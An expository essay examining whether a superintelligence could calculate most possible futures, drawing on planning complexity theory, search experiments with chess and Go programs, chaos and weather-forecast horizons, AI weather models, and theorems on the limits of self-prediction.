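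Covering the likely futures is therefore a far smaller task than covering most possible futures, but it still grows exponentially. Each extra toss multiplies the number of likely sequences by about 1.4, compared with 2 for all sequences. With 10^120 operations, a computer could list every sequence of 398 tosses or the likely sequences of about 850, so restricting the search to likely futures roughly doubles how far ahead it reaches. A less lopsided coin would give a smaller gain.

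Sampling is a much better solution. To estimate the chance of more than 15 tails in 100 tosses, a computer can simulate the 100 tosses ten thousand times and count how often that happens. The typical error is at most half a percentage point. This limit depends on the number of runs, not the number of possible sequences, so ten thousand runs would also be enough for a million tosses. The number of detailed futures is therefore hardly an obstacle for coarse-grained outcomes like this one.

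Sampling needs a model that gets the probabilities right, and it is poor at finding rare disasters. Ten thousand runs have only a 1% chance of including a one-in-a-million event. Sampling also forecasts the results of one plan at a time, and the superintelligence in the premise has 10^120 plans to compare.

### How hard is it to find the best plan?

Computer scientists usually study this question with a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each state an action might lead to, and a reward for each step. If the planner always knows which state it is in, it can work backwards from the end. Suppose the world of the person with ten options a day has only 1,000 possible states. Finding the best option in every state on day 120 takes 10,000 evaluations. Day 119 takes another 10,000, because the planner already knows the value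 of each state on the following day. All 120 days take 1.2 million evaluations instead of 10^120. The number is so much smaller because vast numbers of different courses of action pass through the same few states.

Problems of this kind can be solved in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of states. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) also proved that these problems are among the hardest that can be solved in polynomial time, so running huge numbers of processors in parallel probably cannot speed them up much.

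Unfortunately, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features. A world with 100 yes-or-no features has 2^100 states, and the real world has far more than 100 features. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk studied plans for worlds made of such features in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*. They had earlier found that deciding whether a good plan exists is EXP-complete even when the planner sees everything, which means that in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the size of the world's description. The proof doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

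A planner that sees only part of the world has an even harder problem. It has to base each action on everything it has observed so far, because two situations that look the same may call for different actions. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this version is PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon, even when the description lists every state. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The hardest of them are at least as hard as the NP-complete problems and probably harder. Several cooperating machines that each see a different part of the world face an even harder problem, which is provably intractable.

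Without a time limit, the planning problem can become undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) credits Madani and colleagues with proving this in 1999 for a planner that observes nothing, and the result extends to planners that observe something. Most planners can avoid the difficulty by giving less weight to the distant future. If each year counts for 10% less than the year before, everything after the first century has less than 0.003% of the total weight. The planner can then ignore those later years and solve a finite problem, unless the stakes in them are enormously higher.

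Even a nearly optimal plan can be hard to compute. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that for several problems in which the planner can observe only part of the situation, no fast algorithm can guarantee a plan close to the best unless some widely believed conjectures are false.

All these results concern the worst case, though, and real problems are often much easier. A standard example of a hard problem is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of towns. A hundred towns allow about 5 × 10^155 routes. Ordinary computers routinely find the shortest, and prove that it is the shortest, by ruling out enormous groups of routes together. In 2006 researchers solved a case with 85,900 towns. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) repeats an estimate that a demon using every atom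 in the universe as a processor would need 10^62 centuries to solve the problem for 100 towns, but this assumes that the demon tries the routes one after another.

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined in 2000, is the closest thing in the literature to a formal version of the premise. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. AIXI is uncomputable because working out the weights would require knowing which programs eventually produce an output and which run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this in general. Hutter also designed a computable version that considers only programs up to a chosen length. Its running time doubles with every bit added to that length, and at 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters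 of text, there are about 10^301 programs to consider.

### What AI changed in October 2026

Some beliefs about hard problems have turned out to be wrong. The best-known recent case concerns 3-SAT, which asks whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that involve three variables each. The variables have 2^n possible combinations. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a similar algorithm that an internal Claude model found independently, with no human input.

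The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained the consequences in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems have no fast algorithm, such as finding a large group of people in a network who all know one another. Those arguments have lost their support, although their conclusions may still be true. The new method doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

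OpenAI's algorithm gives no speedup in practice. Its exponent is proportional to n log log n/√(log n) instead of n. Even with the most convenient assumptions about the constant (and logarithms to base 2), this saves nothing at 65,536 variables and only a quarter of the exponent at 2^64 variables. The true constants are much worse. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The matter in the universe couldn't store such an input, since according to Lloyd it can hold only about 10^90 bits, or roughly 2^299.

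The refutation undermines the inference from the number of possibilities to the amount of work. For large enough inputs, the new algorithm counts all the solutions in far fewer steps than there are combinations. The counting argument still holds, because there are still b^d possible courses and a machine that examines 10^120 of them one by one needs at least 10^120 steps. The refutation doesn't affect undecidable problems either, since no algorithm can solve them.

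### Does the world have shortcuts?

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software company founder, makes a more general argument against calculating the future. Some cellular automata, the grids of cells described earlier, produce detailed patterns that no shortcut can predict. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, Wolfram (2023) calls such processes computationally irreducible and expects them to be common in nature. He conjectures that almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple can perform computations as sophisticated as those of any other system, including a brain or a computer. If so, a predictor has no advantage over the thing it is predicting. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram applies the same argument to AI, which he thinks cannot systematically "jump ahead" either.

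Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that irreducibility rules out much less than it seems to. Wolfram gives no formal proof and doesn't define "as many steps" exactly, so Tabatabaei Ghomi considers the possible meanings one by one. One is that no single algorithm can predict the outcome for every starting point, as in Turing's result. But scientists don't need one, because many separate methods could each handle a large class of cases.

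Irreducibility can also mean that no algorithm is more efficient than the process itself. Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates efficiency with bacteria that divide once per generation. Adding the daughters one at a time takes 2^n − 1 additions to reach generation n, doubling the total each generation takes n steps, and computing 2^n directly takes about log n steps. Efficiency in this sense describes how the number of steps grows as n increases without limit. Over any finite period, one algorithm can be faster than another whose steps grow at the same rate, and sometimes faster than one whose steps grow more slowly, so it can still predict the other's result.

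Both meanings of irreducibility also assume an exact answer. Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarser automata, described earlier, were reducible even though the originals were not. Science never achieves perfect precision, certainty or range, so Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that a process can be irreducible and still predictable by any ordinary standard.

This seems right, and Wolfram concedes part of it, since he holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility where prediction works. But the reply proves only that useful shortcuts may exist, and there may be none for the price of wheat. Irreducibility also concerns only the number of steps, so a computer that goes through the same steps faster than the system does can still predict it. This is impossible for the universe as a whole but easy for a small part of it.

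### Planners that do not enumerate

The main objection to all these calculations is that capable planners, like the chess program Stockfish, don't work through every possibility. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 possible chess games, the same as Lloyd's figure for the universe, so no chess program could work through them all.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows how little of the tree of possible moves a program needs to examine. Its neural network estimates how promising each legal move in a position is and who is likely to win. The search follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated, then uses the network's estimate of that position to update the averages for the moves that led there. After many repetitions, the program plays the move it has explored most. The network learns from games the program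 plays against itself. After each game, training adjusts the network's estimates to better match the moves the search explored most and the final result. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six, with the rest drawn. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

The learned estimates reduce both b and d. Estimating how promising the moves are reduces b because the search spends almost no time on most moves, and estimating the winner reduces d because the search can stop long before the end of the game. If a planner seriously considers three options at each move instead of 35 and looks ten moves ahead instead of 80, the number of courses falls from about 10^123 to 59,049.

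AlphaZero was given the rules of the game. Its successor MuZero, which DeepMind described in 2019, had to learn a model of the game from experience. One part of the model turns what the program observes into an internal state. Another predicts how an action changes that state and what immediate reward follows. A third estimates the value of the state and the best moves in it. DeepMind trained the model to predict rewards, values and moves accurately, and the internal state doesn't need enough detail to redraw the screen or the board. In a video game, the model can leave out a moving cloud that never affects the score. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi, and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

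The internal state is in effect a coarse-grained state that the program has learned on its own. The work on automata left open whether coarse prediction can capture the features a planner needs, and in these games it can. In 2026, AI agents based on language models go further in the same direction. Such an agent typically writes a plan in ordinary language, carries out a step, reads the result and revises the plan. It may also try a few alternatives or hand parts of the job to other agents. According to Anthropic, Claude found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm using 14 million tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes. If a model has 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10^120 possible texts 24 tokens long, so an exhaustive search through possible proofs could not have covered even the first sentence.

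In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow similarly argues that AI now delivers many of the benefits expected if P equalled NP, although nobody has shown that it does. If P equalled NP, computers could quickly find any solution that they can quickly check, including any reasonably short proof. Fortnow can think of few practical problems, apart from breaking codes, that would still require P to equal NP.

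A planner that doesn't enumerate every possible future can be far better than people and still overlook one that matters. AlphaZero's judgement came from tens of millions of practice games under exactly the right rules, and nobody can replay the history of the world to train a planner. Even that much practice can leave gaps. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in more than 97% of games by steering it into positions it misjudged. Human amateurs could learn to do the same.

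### How much does extra search help?

If good planners examine only a tiny part of the tree, the value of more computing power depends on how much they gain by examining more of it. Guinn (2020), in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, measured this gain with the chess program Stockfish. Guinn had Stockfish play itself 100 times and stopped each game after 20 moves, which gave 100 different positions. Stockfish then looked for the best move in each, and the number of positions it could examine during the search doubled at each level. At level 20, it could examine 2^20 positions, or about a million. Guinn compared the results with the best three moves from a search of 2^34 positions, about 17 billion, which took around four hours.

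At first, more search helped a great deal, but the improvement soon levelled off. Stockfish was as likely to choose a good move after examining 2^23 positions as after examining 2^30, which is 128 times as many. Beyond about 2^19 positions, each doubling changed its choice only about 5% of the time, and this rate stayed constant up to the largest budgets. Guinn concluded that exponential growth in computing power brings only modest gains in planning, so superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting the future and planning for it. (The same paper has a separate experiment on chaos, which limits foresight in a different way.)

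The experiment is good evidence that searching more of the tree with the same program brings diminishing returns, but it is much weaker evidence for the conclusion about superintelligence. It judged moves by Stockfish's own evaluation after a longer search, so it could not detect a good move that Stockfish underrates however long it searches. Many chess positions also have several moves of about equal value, and switching between them makes little difference to the game. Other changes are rare but can decide it. Guinn estimates that a player who finds a better move just 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60–70% of games.

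Chess programs may also have little room left to improve at this level, since two very strong ones usually draw. We have no reason to assume the same of running a company or designing a vaccine. And the experiment varied only the size of the search, not how the program judged positions. AlphaZero beat Stockfish by judging positions better, while searching about a thousandth as many per second.

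## How far ahead can a chaotic world be predicted?

A planner with unlimited computing power would still have to start from a measurement of the present, and every measurement is slightly wrong. How much this matters depends on the system. If engineers misjudge the speed of a coasting spacecraft by one metre an hour, their forecast of its position is off by 100 metres after 100 hours. The error grows in proportion to time, so measuring the speed ten times more accurately keeps the error within the same limit for ten times as long.

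In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. An error that doubles every second is about a thousand times larger after ten seconds and a million times larger after twenty. This can happen even in a system whose rules involve no chance. Laplace's intellect could still predict such a system because it would start with no error.

The average rate of growth is called the Lyapunov exponent, λ. An initial error δ grows to about δe^(λt) after time t. If Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, the forecast fails at the time T when δe^(λT) = Δ. Taking logarithms gives

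T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

When Δ is the typical difference between two randomly chosen states, T is the forecast horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages. T depends on the initial error only through its logarithm, so the horizon grows only linearly as the error shrinks exponentially. Each tenfold reduction in the error adds 2.3/λ to the horizon.

Guinn demonstrated this in *Limits of the Technological Singularity* with a simple chaotic rule, which squares the present value and subtracts 1.9 to get the next one. Starting from 0.5, the values run −1.65, 0.82, −1.22, −0.40 and so on, without settling into a pattern. If the present value x is wrong by a small amount ε, the next value is wrong by about 2xε, because (x + ε)² − x² = 2xε + ε². An error more than triples when x is −1.65 and shrinks slightly when x is −0.40, but on average it grows.

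Guinn treated x as an object's position in metres, with one step per second, and recorded when the forecast was off by more than 50%.

| Error in the starting position | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| 10^-10 m (one angstrom, about the width of an atom) | 49 steps |
| 10^-16 m | 74 steps |
| 10^-35 m (roughly the Planck length) | about 154 steps |

A million times more precision adds 25 steps, so λ is ln(10^6)/25, or about 0.55 per step. The error therefore grows by roughly 74% with each step. The last row gives almost the same figure. Physicists generally doubt that any measurement could be finer than the Planck length. Reaching it would take about 10^25 times more precision than one angstrom, but would make the horizon only 3.14 times as long.

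Guinn repeated the experiment with three bodies moving under one another's gravity. The same improvement in precision made the prediction horizon 5.6 times as long, increasing it from 1,865 to 10,394 seconds. That is a gain of about six minutes for each extra decimal place.

These multiples depend on how long the horizon was to begin with. The Lyapunov exponent also varies enormously between systems. The solar system, for example, is chaotic, but its errors grow too slowly to matter for planning. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) every five million years. At that rate, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position takes about 115 million years to become as large as the Earth's distance from the Sun.

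### Pinball and the quantum floor

Errors grow much faster in pinball. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, analysed an idealised table with three round discs in a triangle. Each disc has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps L between them are 5 cm. The table has no friction or slope, and the ball loses no energy when it bounces.

Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance db. The ball then strikes the curved surface of the disc at a slightly different point, where the angle of the surface differs by at least db/R. The bounce doubles this difference, so by the time the ball reaches the next disc, the real and predicted paths are at least 2L/R × db apart. With these measurements 2L/R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. This is more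 than the radius of a disc, so it is no longer possible to predict whether the ball will hit the next disc.

Quantum mechanics does limit how far ahead any intelligence could predict the ball, but for something as heavy as a pinball the limit is more than the 12 bounces Heninger gives. Heninger's figure assumes that quantum mechanics makes it impossible to place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle instead limits position and momentum jointly. The more precisely someone fixes the ball's position, the less definite its sideways speed becomes, and an uncertain speed makes the position uncertain by the next collision. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (Albrecht and Phillips, 2012) calculates that the best compromise between the two leaves an uncertainty of about 5 × 10^-17 metres for an ordinary billiard ball, two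 million times smaller than an atom.

If a machine could somehow measure positions two million times more precisely than the atomic scale, an error that grows fivefold per bounce would reach 2.4 cm after 21 bounces, nine bounces later than if it started at the atomic scale. On a billiard table the limit comes sooner, after about eight collisions, because the balls travel further between collisions and each collision multiplies the error about seventyfold.

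Better instruments cannot reduce this minimum uncertainty because, in the standard reading of quantum mechanics, the ball has no more exact combination of position and speed to measure. A quantum calculation doesn't help either. As Heninger explains, it describes the ball as a small packet of waves that spreads at the same rate as the error in an ordinary calculation. After a dozen or two bounces, the quantum calculation gives some probability of finding the ball almost anywhere on the table, so it cannot be used to predict where the ball will be.

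Whether the world is deterministic matters much less for forecasting than for philosophy. Some physicists suspect that deterministic laws underlie quantum mechanics, which would seem to make the future predictable in principle, as Laplace imagined. But a forecaster would have to know the hidden details with extreme precision. According to *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (2025), an error of one Planck length makes a billiard ball's direction completely uncertain after about 16 collisions.

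Quantum uncertainty takes over even faster at small scales. Albrecht and Phillips found that in air and water, it is large enough after a single collision to determine which molecule hits which. They suggest that this noise also determines the outcome of coin tosses. Jostling molecules make the timing of human nerve signals uncertain by about a millisecond, which changes the coin's flight by roughly half a turn. They call this a plausibility argument, and it omits many details. If it is right, no measurement made well before the toss could be used to predict the result, although footage from a fast camera could be once the coin was in the air.

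### Two weeks of weather

Pinball and billiards are idealised examples, but meteorologists have studied for more than sixty years how far ahead they can predict a real chaotic system, the weather. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) made one of the most careful estimates in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* They used the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which divides the globe into cells about 9 km wide. They started ten forecasts from almost identical states of the atmosphere on three days in December 2015 and three in June 2016, and followed them for 20 days as they drifted apart.

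When the starting states differed by as much as present measurement errors, the ten forecasts took 10 to 12 days to become as different as weather maps from random years. When the starting differences were a tenth as large, this took 14 to 15 days. Errors grew at much the same rate in a single pair of ten-day forecasts from an American model with cells 3 km wide. Zhang and colleagues concluded that day-to-day weather outside the tropics can now be usefully forecast about ten days ahead, that up to five more days are possible, and that the limit is about two weeks. Even with the smaller starting differences, the forecasts had no skill after three days for features less than 200 km across, or after five days for those less than 400 km across.

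Zhang and colleagues estimated that improving measurements further, until they are almost perfect, would add only hours or even minutes. By the horizon formula, each further tenfold improvement should add a few more days. But the formula assumes a constant λ, and in the atmosphere small errors grow faster than large ones, since a thundercloud changes within an hour and a high-pressure system over days. More precise measurements confine the errors to smaller and smaller features, where they grow faster and faster before spreading to the large ones. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect.

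Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, turned this into a formula. They took published measurements of error growth in the main American forecasting model and found that the growth rate was about 0.1 × E^(-0.63) per day, where E is the error as a share of its maximum. The horizon is then

T = (1 − δ^0.63)/0.063 days,

which never exceeds 15.9 days, however small δ is. The table compares this with ordinary chaos, using a constant growth rate that gives the same horizon in the first row.

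| Initial error (share of the maximum) | Horizon with a constant growth rate | Horizon in Brisch and Kantz's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 12.2 days | 12.2 days |
| 1/100 | 24.3 days | 15.0 days |
| 1/1,000 | 36.5 days | 15.7 days |
| 1/1,000,000 | 72.9 days | 15.9 days |
| 1/10,000,000,000 | 121.5 days | 15.9 days |

Each extra decimal place of precision extends the forecast by less than a quarter as much time as the one before, so the total extension is finite. The shrinking doubling times in Hutter's example of a singularity also have a finite sum, but here the finite sum limits how far ahead the machine can predict.

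The last rows are extrapolations far beyond the data. A forecasting model has a smallest cell, and nobody has measured how errors grow in real air at every scale down to the molecules. The claim that the horizon is strictly finite is therefore a conjecture. There is better evidence for diminishing returns just beyond present precision, although both estimates rely on simulated atmospheres.

### What AI weather models have changed

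Recent AI weather models, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, learn from about 40 years of reconstructed global weather how the atmosphere tends to change over the next few hours, rather than solving the equations of air flow. They beat the best physics-based models on many common measures up to about ten days ahead and run at least ten thousand times faster. Yet this speed has hardly extended how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Forecasts from the standard version of Pangu-Weather remain useful for about nine days.

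The main challenge to the two-week limit comes from Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They ran GraphCast from 732 starting times in 2020 and repeatedly adjusted each starting state to bring the forecast closer to the actual weather. The adjustments were no larger than typical measurement errors, but they cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 forecasts run with more exact arithmetic, useful skill lasted 27.5 days. If small-scale errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting state should have done this well. Vonich and Hakim suggested that these errors may affect the large-scale weather only weakly.

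The method needs to know the weather it is predicting, so these were not forecasts in the ordinary sense. It proves that a good starting state exists, but not that anyone could have found it in time. In ordinary chaos the true starting state is always a perfect one, and the difficulty is getting close enough to it. GraphCast has this difficulty too. Vonich and Hakim found that its errors double about once a day, which multiplies them by about a billion over 30 days.

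The adjusted starting states may also have made up for faults in GraphCast itself. When Vonich and Hakim fed them to Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. In a November 2026 follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast's internal settings to fit the known weather. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. Making a separate adjustment for each day of the forecast reduced it by 87%. Improvements like these can come from fitting the model to one particular stretch of weather, and Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit.

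It is also unclear whether AI weather models reproduce the butterfly effect. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four models that produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors spread from small scales to large ones, but the models struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single starting date and, in three of the models, the small-scale errors were already near their maximum at the start. NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and machine learning, failed most clearly. Its small-scale errors began more than ten times too weak and did not catch up.

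Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI weather models miss the butterfly effect because their training data leave out the small, fast processes that make errors grow rapidly. They argue that the same omission explains why AI models can be trained to run the weather backwards, which should be practically impossible. Friction and mixing erase small details, so a physics simulation run in reverse amplifies tiny errors until it fails. The AI model nevertheless reconstructed past weather with useful skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for an ordinary forecast.

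To test this, they used a simplified model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on all the variables at very short intervals reproduced the explosive growth of small errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of a network trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals. Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the one-hour version for only 2.0 days. Part of this drop may come from the one-hour version feeding its errors back into itself 24 times as often.

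This supports the coarse-grained version of the premise, because an AI can apparently improve its forecasts by learning the average effect of small processes on large ones, without simulating the small ones. Israeli and Goldenfeld found something similar with automata, and weather is much closer to what a planner cares about. However, researchers cannot use a model that lacks the butterfly effect to measure how much that effect limits real forecasts. The natural limit for predicting large-scale weather could be longer than two weeks, but so far nobody has shown how to use the extra time.

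### What stays predictable

A forecaster can still know a good deal beyond the prediction horizon. For example, the values produced by Guinn's rule always stay between −2 and 2. A rough measurement of the starting value is enough to establish this range, and a more precise measurement doesn't narrow it.

A long run of a stable, realistic weather model can also help to estimate climate, such as how often storms hit Lisbon, but it can't predict when a particular storm will hit. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) compared eight leading models on runs far longer than any useful forecast. Three produced stable and physically realistic weather, including plausible extremes over ten years, although the extremes were somewhat too mild and too rare.

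Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that even the statistics of a chaotic system can become unpredictable. Some chaotic systems have several long-run patterns of behaviour, and a tiny difference at the start can decide which one they follow. In others, the averages drift chaotically. An economy or a political system might well be like this, and its past would then be a poor guide to the range of its possible futures.

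Slow variables can be predicted further ahead than fast ones. The Madden-Julian Oscillation, a pattern of cloud and rain, moves slowly around the tropics and affects weather across the world. The best models can predict it roughly three to four weeks ahead at most. *A Physics-Guided AI Cascaded Corrector Model Significantly Extends Madden-Julian Oscillation Prediction Skill* (2025) describes an AI system that corrects the errors of such models and extends their range by two to eight days. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) describes a model trained to predict only the slow components of the weather. Its forecasts were about as good overall as the European Centre's physics-based forecasts, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

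Some quantities in a chaotic system do not change. Heninger's pinball loses no energy, so it has the same speed after a thousand bounces as after one, and its speed can be predicted long after its position becomes unpredictable. Three bodies in space keep the same total energy and momentum however wildly they move. Many other systems are not chaotic or, like the solar system, are chaotic only over time scales too long to matter.

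A correct forecast does not always help a machine choose between plans. Suppose it is considering a thousand possible dates and routes for a convoy of ships next year. It can use long-run averages to avoid the hurricane season. Within the calm months, its storm forecast is much the same for every plan, so the forecast doesn't help it choose between dates. Each plan would also disturb the air slightly differently, and within weeks this would change the weather in ways the machine could not calculate.

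### Does the argument prove too much?

Heninger and Johnson use "headroom" to mean the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible, even for a superintelligence. Headroom can be small because people already do the task almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or because the task is so hard that nobody could do it well. Chaos makes many predictions this hard. If Zhang and colleagues are right, weather forecasting has perhaps five days of headroom left, so a superintelligence could extend forecasts by no more than that. Heninger and Johnson accept that many other tasks have ample headroom.

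A common reply to arguments from chaos is that the same reasoning would show that people can't plan either. In the crudest version of the argument, a superintelligence couldn't plan well enough to outwit humanity because plans depend on predictions and much of the world is chaotic and so unpredictable. But people clearly can plan, since they run airlines through bad weather and land probes on other planets. To rule out only the machine, the argument needs the further assumption that people have already found nearly all the regularities in the world that anyone could use. That is hard to defend when science keeps finding more. Weather forecasts, for example, gained about three useful days in the 30 years before Zhang's study.

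The reply is a strong objection to Guinn's low expectations of superintelligent machines. The experiments show how slowly the horizon grows in two chaotic systems, but not how many human failures of prediction are due to chaos rather than missing data, unknown rules or lack of time. A chemist who cannot tell which of a million compounds will kill a bacterium may not know enough chemistry, and a machine that knew more could do far better. Even small gains in foresight can be valuable, as Guinn acknowledges with the example of a trader who sees five seconds further ahead than everyone else.

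The reply is weaker against Heninger and Johnson, who claim only that performance on particular tasks is tightly limited. Heninger also anticipated it for pinball, where good players mostly keep the ball away from the parts of the table they cannot predict. The reply does not support the premise that a machine could calculate most possible futures, because people plan successfully in a chaotic world without doing so.

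## Can a predictor foresee a world that contains itself and other predictors?

Forecasting a storm doesn't change its course, but forecasting what people will do often changes what they do. If a newspaper predicts a petrol shortage, drivers fill their tanks and help to cause one. A superintelligence's forecasts can also affect what happens, because it is part of the world it forecasts and would act on its predictions.

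The hardest case for such a predictor is a counterpredictive device, a machine that does the opposite of any prediction it receives about itself. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that flashes a red light when given the prediction "green" and a green light when given "red". A beginner could program the box, and it involves no chance. Laplace's intellect should therefore be able to predict the flash, but any prediction it gives the box will be false.

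Ismael, a philosopher of physics, resolves the puzzle in two parts. The first is that, under determinism, only the complete state of the world fixes what happens next, because something outside any smaller collection of facts could always interfere. A predictor inside the world could gather facts forever without learning that it has them all. Relativity makes this worse, because a flash one second from now can depend on anything happening now within 300,000 kilometres of the box, and light from most of those events has not yet reached the predictor. Determinism therefore doesn't guarantee that any predictor inside the world can know enough to predict what happens next.

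The second part matters more for the box, since distant events hardly ever affect a box on a table. The prediction is one of the causes of the flash. To work out which light will come on, the predictor has to know what it will tell the box, and as soon as it knows that, it has a reason to say something else. A bystander who sees the message can predict the flash without this difficulty. So can the predictor if it keeps its real prediction to itself, for example by telling the box "red" while expecting green. But it can't truthfully tell the box which light will come on.

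Keeping a forecast secret doesn't always help. Ismael mentions an older version of the puzzle by the philosopher Michael Scriven, in which the device runs the predictor's calculation itself and then does the opposite of the result. The outcome then depends on which of them has more information and finishes first. A machine that acts on its forecasts also reveals some of them, as a trader does by buying shares. Ismael notes that these effects are negligible for the tides in New Zealand but very disruptive in elections and stock markets.

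### What can a predictor know about itself?

David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, proved that every predictor has a blind spot of this kind. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, defines an "inference device" as anything that someone can set up in various ways and that then answers yes or no. The device infers a fact about the world if, for every question of the form "Does this quantity have that value?", some set-up makes its answer correct in every possible history of the universe that includes the set-up. This covers observing, remembering and controlling things as well as predicting them. The first theorem takes three steps:

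1. The device is part of the universe, so its answer is a fact about the universe.
2. Ask the device whether its answer will be "no".
3. If it answers "yes", the answer was not "no", so it is wrong. If it answers "no", the answer was "no", so it is wrong again.

Every device is therefore unable to infer at least one fact. The proof assumes that the device is inside the universe, can give either answer and must be certain of being right. It doesn't assume chaos, quantum mechanics or any limit on computing power, and it holds even if the device answers after the event. Adding a second device to infer what the first one can't doesn't help, because the two together are another device, which also has some fact it cannot infer.

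Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong, at least on one reading, even if the universe is deterministic. But the theorem does less damage to the premise that a superintelligence can calculate most possible futures, because it relies on a question about the device's own answer. A machine that fails on that question could still correctly predict the price of wheat for every year of the century. The theorem also applies to answers given with certainty, and a machine allowed to answer with a probability can avoid some problems of this kind, as the reflective oracles described below do.

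The philosopher Karl Popper made a broader argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which also has three steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. No predictor, human or machine, can predict by scientific methods what it will itself discover later. To predict the content of tomorrow's discovery is to make the discovery today.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

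The second step is convincing when applied to the content of a predictor's own discoveries, but not to other facts about them, such as their timing. In 1990 geneticists could predict that they would read most of the human genome within about fifteen years, although they couldn't predict the sequence. The step also doesn't rule out one predictor foreseeing what another will learn, as teachers do with their pupils. A superintelligence might foresee many human discoveries by making them first. The third step holds only if the unknown discoveries will change whatever is being forecast. Popper accepted that some social forecasts are possible, and ten-year population forecasts, for example, rarely depend on new physics. His argument is strongest during an intelligence explosion, when the machine's knowledge would be growing fastest and changing the world most.

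Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply a similar idea to the machine's decisions in an essay on AI safety. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain how it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. They conclude that no fairly simple method can predict the system's decisions with certainty, because the system could run the method on itself and know its decision before weighing the reasons. They admit that the argument doesn't rule out probabilistic predictions, since people can be fairly sure without much thought that they won't have ice cream for dinner. It also doesn't rule out a predictor more complex than the system.

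They suspect that all this reflects a general trade-off, in which greater intelligence makes a system harder to predict. That is plausible for individual steps, such as a strong chess program's moves, but not as a general rule. Greater intelligence also removes mistakes, which are one source of unpredictability. For example, a game of noughts and crosses between two experts always ends in a draw, whereas either player may win a game between beginners.

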